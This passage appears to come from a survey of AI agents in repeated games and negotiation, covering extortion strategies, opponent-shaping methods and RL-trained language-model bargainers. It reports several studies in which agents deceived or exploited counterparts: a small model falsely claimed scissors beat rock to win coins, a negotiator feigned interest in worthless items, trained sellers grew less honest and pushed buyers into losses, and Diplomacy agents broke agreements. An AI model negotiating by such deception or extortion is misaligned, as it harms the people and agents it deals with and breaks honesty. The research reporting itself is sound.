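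(own score − P) = k·(other's score − P)

The scores are averages per round over a long game. The player chooses the extortion factor, k. The strategy is tit-for-tat when k = 1. With a larger k, the extortioner never scores below its opponent, according to *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*.

The extortioner only has to remember the previous round. The table shows one strategy that enforces k = 3.

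| Last round | Extortioner's gain over P | Other's gain over P | Own gain − 3 × other's gain | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the other cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the extortioner has just cooperated, its chance of cooperating again is 1 + n/26, where n is the number in the fourth column. If it has just defected, its chance of cooperating next is n/26. The fourth column is therefore proportional to how much each outcome raises or lowers the extortioner's cooperation in the next round, on average. Over a long game these changes average out to zero, because its rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. So the extortioner's gain minus three times the other player's gain also averages zero, which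 is the equation above with k = 3.

The other player can now raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. Its best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4, so it gets (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The other player gets 21/11, or about 1.91. Together they get 5.64, compared with 6 if both always cooperated.

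Extortion wastes 9% of the surplus and cuts the victim's share from 50% to 25%. The victim earns 1.09 less per round than under mutual cooperation but 0.91 more than under mutual defection, so a victim who only looks for its own best reply gives in.

A victim can refuse by always defecting, which leaves both players with a payoff of 1. The extortioner then loses k times as much as the victim, compared with what each would get if the victim complied. At k = 10, compliance would give the extortioner 4.13 and the victim 1.31, so refusing lowers the extortioner's payoff by 3.13 and the victim's by only 0.31. Press and Dyson compared this to an ultimatum, and thought only a player with a theory about its opponent's mind could do better than comply. Such a player might hold out in the hope that the extortioner would settle for less. *Outlearning extortioners* takes up this idea and argues that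 unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

Extortion therefore works best on an opponent that can find its best reply but doesn't consider that the extortioner might also change strategy. Holding out only makes sense if the extortioner can adapt; otherwise, complying is the victim's best reply.

### Extortion and generosity in a population

Two extortioners do badly against each other. If both use k = 3, each one's gain over P must be three times the other's, which is only possible if both gains are zero. Once both have defected in the same round, neither ever cooperates again, and both get 1 per round from then on.

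Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2013) studied what happens when strategies compete in an evolving population, where those with higher scores spread. They found that "generous" strategies do well. A generous player ties the scores together at R, the payoff of mutual cooperation, instead of at P:

(R − own score) = k·(R − other's score)

If cooperation breaks down, the generous player loses more than its opponent. Two generous players with k above 1 lose nothing, for the same reason that two extortioners gain nothing, so both get 3. The table gives scores when k = 3 for both strategies.

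| Strategy | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player | Against a player who learns its best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 1 | 2.5 | 3.73 |
| Generous | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

An extortioner beats a generous player 2.5 to 1.5, yet a player facing either of these fixed strategies would score higher by being generous. Extortion is the better choice only against an opponent who adapts to it. Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies could replace the non-cooperative strategies in Press and Dyson's family in all but the smallest populations. The table shows why population size matters. One extortioner among two generous players averages 2.5, while the generous players average 2.25. With four generous players, the extortioner still averages 2.5, but the generous players average 2.63 because they mostly play each other.

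That is encouraging for a population of AI agents only if successful agents spread and meet one another. A principal whose agent mostly faces adaptable counterparts would still profit from extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs that used either an extortionate or a generous strategy. When the game was long and people knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Perhaps people saw less point in resisting a machine.

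### Learning that anticipates learning

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies mathematically, but AI agents can also find ways to influence each other through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. A naive learner assumes that its actions won't change what the other agent learns, so defecting a little more often always seems to earn more reward. Two naive learners therefore usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

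Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that takes the other agent's next learning step into account. Let θ1 and θ2 be the numbers that determine how the two agents behave, and let V1 and V2 be their expected rewards. A naive learner changes θ1 to increase V1 at the current θ2. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase its reward after the other agent has learned:

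V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), where Δθ2 = η·∂V2/∂θ2

The second expression says that the other agent moves in whatever direction raises its own reward, with step size η. If each agent has a single number to adjust, the LOLA agent's update, with step size δ, is

change in θ1 = δ·(∂V1/∂θ1) + δ·η·(∂V1/∂θ2)·(∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2)

The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much the agent would benefit from a change in the other's behaviour by how far it can steer the other's learning towards that change. Suppose θ2 is B's tendency to cooperate and θ1 is how strongly A's cooperation depends on what B did last. A benefits when B cooperates more, so the first factor is positive. When A responds more strongly to B's last move, B has more to gain from cooperating, so the second factor is positive too. The product therefore pushes A towards reciprocity, even if this brings A no immediate reward.

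LOLA accounts for only one learning step ahead, and it needs a model of how the other agent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that removes both limits. It treats a sequence of games as one larger game. After each game, the opponent updates its behaviour and M-FOS chooses how its own agent will play the next one. M-FOS maximises total reward over the sequence, so it can accept an early loss if that changes what the opponent learns. It learns by trial and error how the opponent reacts, so it doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule.

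Both groups used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The table also shows gains over mutual defection, and the largest possible joint gain is 2.

| Pair | Scores | Joint gain | Second agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99, −1.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28, −1.54 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
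| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04, −1.04 | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51, −2.14 | 1.35 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | 1.98 | 0.99 |

The first three rows come from Foerster and colleagues, and the last two from Lu and colleagues. Comparing results across the two papers seems fair, since Lu and colleagues repeated the match between LOLA and a naive learner and got nearly the same scores.

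A naive learner is better off facing LOLA than facing another naive learner. LOLA creates most of the joint gain, though it also takes the larger share. M-FOS creates a slightly larger joint gain than LOLA but leaves the naive learner worse off than if both sides had defected.

M-FOS harms the naive learner more than extortion alone could, because extortion can't push a victim below P if the victim finds its best reply. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often enough, then keeps switching between something like extortion and plain defection. The learner improves in small steps, so it is always still adapting to a policy that M-FOS has already dropped. Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an opponent that could see its next policy and compute the best reply. M-FOS still scored −0.71, with a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion, although nobody had programmed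 that strategy into it.

The same pattern appeared in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid and lose points when the other picks up coins of their colour. Two naive learners scored 4.25 each. When a naive learner played M-FOS, it scored −24.62 and M-FOS scored 44.26, so the combined score was more than double that of two naive learners, even though the naive learner did far worse. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each.

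### When equals cooperate

An agent that tries to exploit a naive learner can count on the learner to keep adapting in its favour, but if it tries to exploit another shaper, it meets retaliation and its own learning then moves in the direction its opponent prefers. This helps explain why two shapers cooperate. If neither can gain much by exploiting the other, reciprocity gives both of them most of the surplus. When Foerster and colleagues gave one agent an extra level of anticipation, so that it expected its opponent to use LOLA, it scored −1.17 and the ordinary LOLA agent scored −1.14. Both would have scored higher if both had used ordinary LOLA.

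That result doesn't show that equals will always cooperate. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false when it plays a copy of itself. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape their opponent without adapting themselves. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, each driver scores −100 in a crash. A LOLA agent tends to go straight to make the other swerve, and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. This resembles the race to commit in the 60/40 game, and here the cause is an ability that helps against weaker opponents.

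M-FOS agents also needed help to cooperate with copies of themselves. Lu and colleagues first trained each one against naive learners and then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. They warned that learning without such a schedule is unstable and depends heavily on where the agents start. A newer method, DUOS, doesn't seem to need the schedule. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports that a version trained only against itself reached mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, in Chicken and in Stag Hunt, where both players do best by hunting the stag together. In the Coin Game, DUOS's reward stayed near zero for the first few games and overtook that of M-FOS after the tenth. But DUOS had far more training in the Coin Game than M-FOS, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

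An agent that can shape its opponent's learning can still be exploited by an agent that is better at it. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways. Trained one way, it scored −0.73 against LOLA, while LOLA scored −2.09, which is worse than mutual defection. Trained the other way, the two agents scored −1.03 and −1.02, which is almost full cooperation. The outcome therefore depended on how the researchers optimised the stronger agent as well as on what its method made possible.

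### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's update requires a great deal of computation for large neural networks, because the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found a rule that needs much less computation and proved that LOLA's update can take a similar form under certain conditions.

The rule uses advantages. An action's advantage is how much more reward the agent expects from it than from its usual behaviour in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's own advantage A1 at time t with

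A1(t) + β·γ·[sum over earlier times k of γ^(t−k)·A1(k)]·A2(t)

A2(t) is the other agent's advantage, γ discounts rewards further away in time, and β sets the strength of the effect. The sum in brackets measures how well things have recently gone for agent 1. The extra term encourages actions that help the other agent if things have gone well for agent 1, and actions that hurt the other agent if they have gone badly.

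Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and 1 for the other agent, and β·γ is 0.5. If the sum in brackets is 2, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, so agent 1 learns to take the action. If the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −1.5, so agent 1 learns to avoid it. With more than two agents, the formula adds one such term for each other agent, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows.

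In the prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and constant defectors couldn't exploit them. The researchers also tried a simple negotiation game in which two agents value items differently and each says how much of every item it wants. Ordinary learners bid high for everything and got low returns. Agents trained to maximise the sum of both rewards did well with each other, but ordinary learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents did well with each other and held their own against constant defectors.

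Commons Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back if players pick too many, was a harder test. Five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two exploiters. The agents scored 1.63 on a scale where random play gets 0 and a baseline trained as an exploiter gets 1, and no other method scored above 0.94. For this test, however, the researchers chose the best of ten training runs, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably the method works.

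### Language models that learn from each other

Language models often cooperate in social dilemmas because of their initial training, but this tendency may not survive further training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games, and all of them ended up playing greedily.

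One of the games, Trust-and-Split, is closer to bargaining than the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents have ten coins to divide. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then each says how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their demands. They do best if both are honest and the one who values the coins more takes them all, which gives each about 50 per round on average. If both always ask for everything, each averages 27.5.

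The table shows results for three kinds of agent, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Greedy agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, and cooperators learned to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Greedy and cooperator | 50.6 | 17.5 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
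| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |

Replacing one greedy agent with a cooperator raises the total payoff by 13.1, but it lowers that side's payoff by 10 and raises the remaining greedy agent's by 23.1. An Advantage Alignment agent loses only 1.3 against a greedy agent, compared with being greedy itself, and gains 14.1 when paired with another Advantage Alignment agent. It exploits unconditional cooperators, but they still score much higher than they do against a greedy opponent.

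Piche and colleagues then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a fresh 7-billion-parameter agent against opponents that no longer learned. One was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to exploit the larger model. Sometimes the learner claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the larger model accepted this. The same training against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent produced cooperation, because that agent punished greed and resumed cooperating when its opponent did.

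This result suggests that a model does not have to be generally stronger than its opponent to exploit it. The exploiter was a small model that had thousands of chances to find one opponent's weak points. That opponent, GPT-OSS-120B, was using little reasoning effort and might have spotted the false claim if it had reasoned more. A similar experiment with GPT-5 nano had the same outcome, but the researchers ran it only once.

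In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested shaping on language models. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts the idea behind M-FOS to a model with 2 billion parameters. The shaper receives a running count of past outcomes and updates only after its opponent has completed several rounds of learning. The table compares games between two naive learners with games between a shaper and a naive learner.

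| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner | Total before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 | 2.00 → 4.06 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 | 4.00 → 3.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 | 2.60 → 7.92 |

The same method raised the total payoff at the weaker agent's expense in the prisoner's dilemma, shifted payoff from one agent to the other in Chicken, and made both agents much better off in Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, the shaper can't gain by holding the other agent back, because it needs a partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper scores highest when it defects and the other agent cooperates, and its training of the naive learner brought about almost exactly that outcome. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards to favor mutual cooperation, the naive learner's score rose to 2.86. Who benefits from shaping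 therefore depends a great deal on the shaper's rewards.

These experiments used a small model that could choose between only two actions. The main ones paired a shaper with a naive learner, so they don't show how two shapers would affect each other. A model that no longer learns is safe from this kind of shaping, although someone can still train another agent against it, as the GPT-OSS-120B experiment shows. But if developers retrain their agents on records of past negotiations, a counterpart could influence what the next version learns.

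Advantage Alignment isn't a ready-made defence either. Two of eight training runs by Piche and colleagues ended in greedy play, and when they applied the same settings to a different model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which rival firms have good reason to keep private. Agents trained in simulation may still be able to use what they learned against unfamiliar agents, since they don't need this information after training. Piche and colleagues tested the method only with two players at a time.

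### Does a larger model help?

The methods above change how an agent learns. Joel Leibo and colleagues (2017) instead kept the learning method the same and varied the agents' capacity, training ordinary reinforcement learners with neural networks of different sizes in two simple video games. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught.

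Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggested that capacity helps an agent learn whichever behaviour is more complicated. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone. On this account, greater capacity does not generally favour cooperation or conflict. Applying the result directly to modern language models would be risky, because they are vastly larger and already know how to cooperate and fight, but it does show why a trend from one game may reverse in another.

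More capacity can even hurt the agent that has it. *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) studies agents that choose from larger or smaller sets of possible policies. A larger set makes an agent more expressive because it includes every policy in the smaller set and adds others. These extra options can't worsen the agent's best available outcome if nobody else reacts, but they can if another agent does.

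The theorem applies to two-player games with smooth, convex losses and a single equilibrium, at which neither player's choice is at the boundary of its options. The second player must also respond when the first changes its choice. If the equilibrium isn't Pareto efficient, some restriction on the first player's options will produce an equilibrium that is better for the first player.

For example, suppose two partners want to put 4 units of work into a project. If A does x units and B does y, each one's loss is the square of the shortfall plus the square of its own effort, so A's loss is (4 − x − y)² + x² and B's is (4 − x − y)² + y². In equilibrium, each does 4/3 units and has a loss of about 3.56. Now suppose that A can do at most 1 unit. B responds by doing 1.5, so A's loss falls to 3.25 and B's rises to 4.5. Being less able makes A better off, but it raises their combined loss from 7.11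 to 7.75.

The limit works like a commitment, because without it A would do more and B would then do less. But a more capable agent that could credibly refuse to do more than 1 unit would get the same benefit, so the harm comes from having options that the agent can't credibly give up. Handina and Mazumdar also show that greater expressiveness never lowers an agent's payoff when it moves first and the other player responds to its choice.

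Their result shows that a helpful restriction exists, but it doesn't imply that smaller models usually bargain better. Finding the restriction may require knowing the other side's losses, and a badly chosen one could easily do harm. In one of their simulated 50-stage games, the first player's payoff generally rose as they narrowed its choice of policies, but it could fall along the way.

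## Training agents to negotiate

Most of the agents in those repeated games chose between a few fixed moves. A negotiator also has to come up with offers and, usually, to talk. Researchers generally teach this by having the agent imitate recorded negotiations and then practise with reinforcement learning. How the agent ends up negotiating depends largely on whose gains the reward includes.

### Early experiments

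The early experiments used systems far simpler than today's language models, so their results are mainly of historical interest. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each person, but they valued the items differently and couldn't see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got 0.

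A small neural network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues improved it in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the agent practised against a fixed copy of the imitator and learned to raise its own score. With planning, it drafted ten messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result. In the table, failed negotiations score 0 for both sides.

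| Agent | Opponent | Agent's score | Opponent's score | Total | Deals reached | Deals that were Pareto efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Imitator | 5.4 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 88% | 50% |
| With reinforcement learning | Imitator | 7.1 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 90% | 59% |
| With planning | Imitator | 7.3 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 93% | 64% |
| With both | Imitator | 8.3 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 94% | 75% |
| Imitator | Person | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 77% | 66% |
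| With reinforcement learning | Person | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 67% | 69% |
| With planning | Person | 5.2 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 72% | 78% |
| With both | Person | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 57% | 82% |

Against the imitator, the agent with both improvements raised the total value by 15%, but the imitator's share fell by a third, which left it worse off. Planning alone produced almost the same total and did much less harm to the imitator, which lost only 0.4 points.

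People didn't give in so easily. Counting failed negotiations, the agent with both improvements averaged slightly less against them than the imitator had, while the people's average fell from 5.8 to 4.2. The agent's deals were more often efficient, but it reached far fewer of them. Lewis and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning produced better negotiators against humans holds for the agent's score in completed deals, but not for its average across all negotiations.

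Lewis and colleagues also found cases in which an agent pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to it, so it could later "compromise" by giving the item up. Nobody had programmed this trick, and the people in the training data were generally honest. Lewis and colleagues don't report how often it happened.

An agent can learn to bargain too hard even when its reward exactly measures its own payoff. Suppose it can ask for half the surplus, which the other side accepts 95% of the time, or for 80%, which the other side accepts 70% of the time. The higher demand earns the agent 56% of the surplus on average instead of 47.5%, so training favours it. The other side's average falls from 47.5% to 14%, and the joint gain falls from 95% to 70%, but neither loss affects the reward. An agent rewarded for the joint gain would make the lower demand, but it would also accept almost any terms to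 avoid a breakdown, which makes it easy to exploit.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) compared selfish agents with prosocial ones, whose reward included the other agent's payoff. The agents divided items with hidden values and could communicate through formal proposals or through symbols that had no fixed meaning and weren't binding. Selfish agents learned to negotiate fairly with proposals but couldn't make good use of the symbols. Prosocial agents learned to use the symbols to find good divisions. This makes sense, because a selfish listener has little reason to trust a message that doesn't commit the sender to anything. Lewis and colleagues' agents, by contrast, had learned human language first, so their messages already had meanings that could mislead.

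Agents may break the agreements they make. Kramár and colleagues (2022) studied this in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form non-binding alliances. Agents that could agree on joint plans did better than agents that couldn't communicate, but those that kept their agreements were vulnerable to others that broke theirs. When the honest agents punished those that broke agreements, cheating became much less advantageous. Punishment can work in Diplomacy because the game lasts many turns, but an agent cheated in a one-off sale may never get the chance to retaliate.

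### When agents learn different ideas of fairness

Even honest agents can fail to agree if training has given them different ideas of fairness, the normative disagreement described earlier. Stastny and colleagues studied this in a repeated game in which two players, A and B, each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0.

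Bach gives the larger total, and Stravinsky gives the worse-off party more. Tossing a coin gives the two parties 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the Nash solution. All three choices are therefore defensible. If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3) instead, every impartial rule would lead to the coin toss.

The researchers trained some agents with LOLA, the opponent-shaping method described above. For others, they chose a welfare function, and the agents learned to cooperate in whatever way maximised it and to punish an opponent that defected. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs.

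In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, which have only one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the concert game and an unequal version of the Coin Game, they did slightly worse if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones. LOLA agents also failed in the concert game, even though nobody had given them different ideas of fairness, because agents from separate training runs had learned to choose different concerts. An agent that negotiates well with the partner it trained with may therefore do badly with one it didn't train with.

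In the unequal Coin Game, a dispute about fairness can turn into punishment. The agents get the highest total by always collecting shared coins together, but this benefits one of them more. An agent trained to care about equality sometimes takes a coin of its own to make up the difference. Its partner may treat this as defection and retaliate.

To prevent this, Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which can follow more than one idea of fairness. Their agent starts with one welfare function from a list of acceptable ones. If the opponent seems to be following a different function, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour that looks like real defection. In the concert game, coordination failed only if the two agents' lists shared no function.

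Flexibility also has a drawback, however. The table shows roughly what A and B get per round when each either accepts either concert or insists on its preferred one, ignoring any rounds lost before they settle on one.

| | B accepts either | B insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts either** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is the same situation as in the 60/40 game. A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one is exploited only in the sense that it gets less than it would from the coin toss. It still gets more than it would if it were stubborn too.

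The method also needs a way to distinguish a different idea of fairness from greed. Stastny and colleagues' agents could do this because they knew each other's rewards. When values are private, a greedy agent could present a selfish demand as a fair one. The researchers also wrote the list of welfare functions and the switching rule by hand, so the experiments don't show that agents would learn this flexibility themselves.

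### Training language models to haggle

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle over the price of a single item for up to ten rounds. Each side knew only its own reservation price, a condition under which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that full efficiency is generally impossible. In some cases the buyer's reservation price was below the seller's, so the right outcome was no sale. The models made binding offers through a separate command, so the researchers didn't have to guess whether a message contained one.

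Before training any models, they ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five existing ones, all from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's o3 bargained hardest and still closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, compared with about twice for the others, and then came down quickly. This let it find out how much each buyer would pay without losing many sales. When a worthwhile sale was possible, it made one 96% of the time and took 77% of the surplus. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it made the fewest deals and got only 24% of the surplus in the deals it made.

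Flash's results show that the deal rate alone is a poor guide to how the weaker party fares. When Flash bought from o3 instead of a copy of itself, its deal rate rose slightly, from 89% to 91.5%, but its share of the surplus in those deals fell from 30% to 12%. If failed negotiations are counted as zero, its share of the available surplus fell from about 27% to 11%.

As a buyer, o3 also drew some sellers into deals they should have refused. When no worthwhile sale was possible, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time. Such a deal destroys value because the seller loses more than the buyer gains. The instructions for all five models recommended aggressive opening offers, so the tournament partly measured how well the models followed this advice.

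The researchers then trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. In the first stage, the models imitated negotiations that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. In the second, they used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed. A model tried each negotiation eight times, and training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

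R = 0.5·(valid format) + 0.5·(commands that run) + 0.5·(consistency) + (own surplus share)

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The consistency term penalises, for example, accepting a worse offer than one the agent has already refused. The last term is 0 if there is no deal or if the agent accepts a deal at a loss. The reward doesn't include GPT-4.1's payoff.

Each cell in the next table gives the average percentages of the available surplus that go to Qwen and GPT-4.1, in that order, when a worthwhile sale was possible. Each percentage is the deal rate that Bergemann and colleagues report multiplied by that side's share in completed deals. The two percentages add up to the joint gain, apart from rounding.

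| Qwen agent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 16, 54 | 35, 51 | 14, 56 |
| 8B seller | 26, 54 | 43, 28 | 25, 53 |
| 14B buyer | 23, 75 | 32, 40 | 21, 75 |
| 14B seller | 38, 59 | 29, 21 | 40, 59 |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, and their share in completed deals rose in every case. The smaller buyer also made more deals, so its payoff more than doubled while GPT-4.1 lost very little. The buyer had negotiated so poorly before training that basic competence created value. The larger seller raised its share from 39% to 58%, but it closed only 49% of possible deals instead of 97%, which left both sides worse off.

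Some of what the models learned carried over to negotiations with o3-mini, which they hadn't faced in training. On the cheapest items, the smaller buyer's share of the surplus in deals with o3-mini rose from 1.8% before training to 31.5% after imitation.

Reinforcement learning then undid nearly all of this, and the models went back to making about as many deals as before on about the same terms. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. An agent receives a reward of 0 whether it sensibly walks away or accepts a loss, so training pushes it to close deals. The smaller seller's results fit this explanation well. When no worthwhile sale was possible, the seller sold to o3-mini at a loss 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

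That can't be the whole explanation. The last term of the reward measures the smaller buyer's payoff, which fell on average from 35% to 14% of the surplus during reinforcement learning. An agent that maximised that term would have kept the tougher style it had learned from imitation. Perhaps the other terms outweighed this one, or perhaps the training didn't work very well. The researchers call their work a pilot study, with one training opponent and two model sizes.

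The trained models faced only GPT-4.1 and o3-mini in testing, never an untrained Qwen3. The results therefore show how much a weaker agent can gain by training to face a stronger one, but not how a trained agent treats an untrained one that started out equally capable.

### Training for profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) ran that test. In its game, a buyer and a seller exchange messages and repeat Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer procedure for several rounds or until they trade. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so every sale is worthwhile. The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's limit. GPT-5.2, which could see both limits, rated how honest the agents were about their own limits, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side even against their own interests).

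In the first test, five untrained models each played against itself. The agent that knew its opponent's limit did worse than the one that didn't, although theory predicts that it will have the advantage. When only the seller knew both limits, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller got 29% of the surplus and the buyer got 70%. The same pattern appeared in all five models and in both roles. The informed agents typically made misleading claims, with honesty ratings between 1.0 and 1.3, but gained little from them. They tended to make concessions when the uninformed side opened with an extreme offer.

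The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with two variants of reinforcement learning, GRPO and CISPO. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, or 0 if it made no deal. After training, the agents got much better prices from an untrained copy of the same model. A trained buyer that knew the seller's limit moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty rating fell by about 0.35. Trained sellers that knew the buyer's limit raised the price by 35% of the surplus with GRPO and 47% with CISPO, and their honesty ratings fell by 0.44 and 0.72 respectively.

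The CISPO seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid. The buyer's average payoff fell from 63% of the surplus to −3%, so the buyer would have been better off refusing to negotiate. The deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points, which shrank the joint gain because every deal in this game creates value.

Bergemann and colleagues also rewarded agents for their own share but got almost the opposite result. One likely reason is that the opponents differed. GPT-4.1 almost never accepted a loss from the Qwen models, whereas an untrained Qwen3-8B could be pushed past its limit, so a seller that practised against it could profit from learning to push. Also, only Bergemann and colleagues' models had already learned tough bargaining by imitation before this training. An agent's reward alone therefore doesn't determine how hard it will learn to bargain.

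Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both roles against itself, but this didn't restore the balance between buyer and seller. When only the buyer knew both limits, two copies of the CISPO version captured 83% of the available surplus, compared with 90% for two untrained agents. The seller's payoff rose by 15 percentage points and the buyer's fell by 22. If the buyer kept its untrained agent against the same trained seller, it lost 23 points, so using an equally trained agent reduced its loss by only about one point.

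This result differs from the earlier sealed-offer example, in which a buyer recovered most of its loss by becoming as strategic as the seller. Here the model had learned to sell much better than it bought, so equal training did not make the two sides equally effective. The result also comes from only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Some of the drop in honesty scores may reflect the judge's disapproval of a greedy price rather than more false statements. In one example, the untrained and trained agents opened with nearly identical remarks about wanting a fair price for a bag of salt. The trained seller asked for $7.00, which was more than the buyer's limit of $6.17, and they closed at $6.50. The judge rated the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the problem lies more in the offers than in the language.

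Bergemann and colleagues propose training with a penalty for deals made at a loss and a wider range of opponents. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recommend careful reward design, outside checks on honesty or training against deception. The penalty for losses would protect the trained agent, but it wouldn't stop that agent from pushing its counterpart into a loss. Neither group tried including the counterpart's payoff in the reward, which Cao and colleagues had done with their prosocial agents.

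## What capability gaps do in language-model negotiation

Most people who delegate a negotiation will write instructions for a general-purpose language model rather than train a special agent. These models differ widely in ability, and it used to be unclear whether the more capable model would do better. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had models negotiate with one another and found that even the strongest sometimes lost to weaker opponents.

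Zhang and colleagues have since tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games. The agents divided a set of items, bargained over a treaty or chose which public projects to fund. The researchers measured capability by each model's LMArena Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous chatbot answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. The rating doesn't directly measure bargaining skill.

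As capability rose, agents captured more of the joint gain, and stronger agents took more from weaker ones. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of existing models. When the agents' interests conflicted most, however, results no longer improved steadily with capability.

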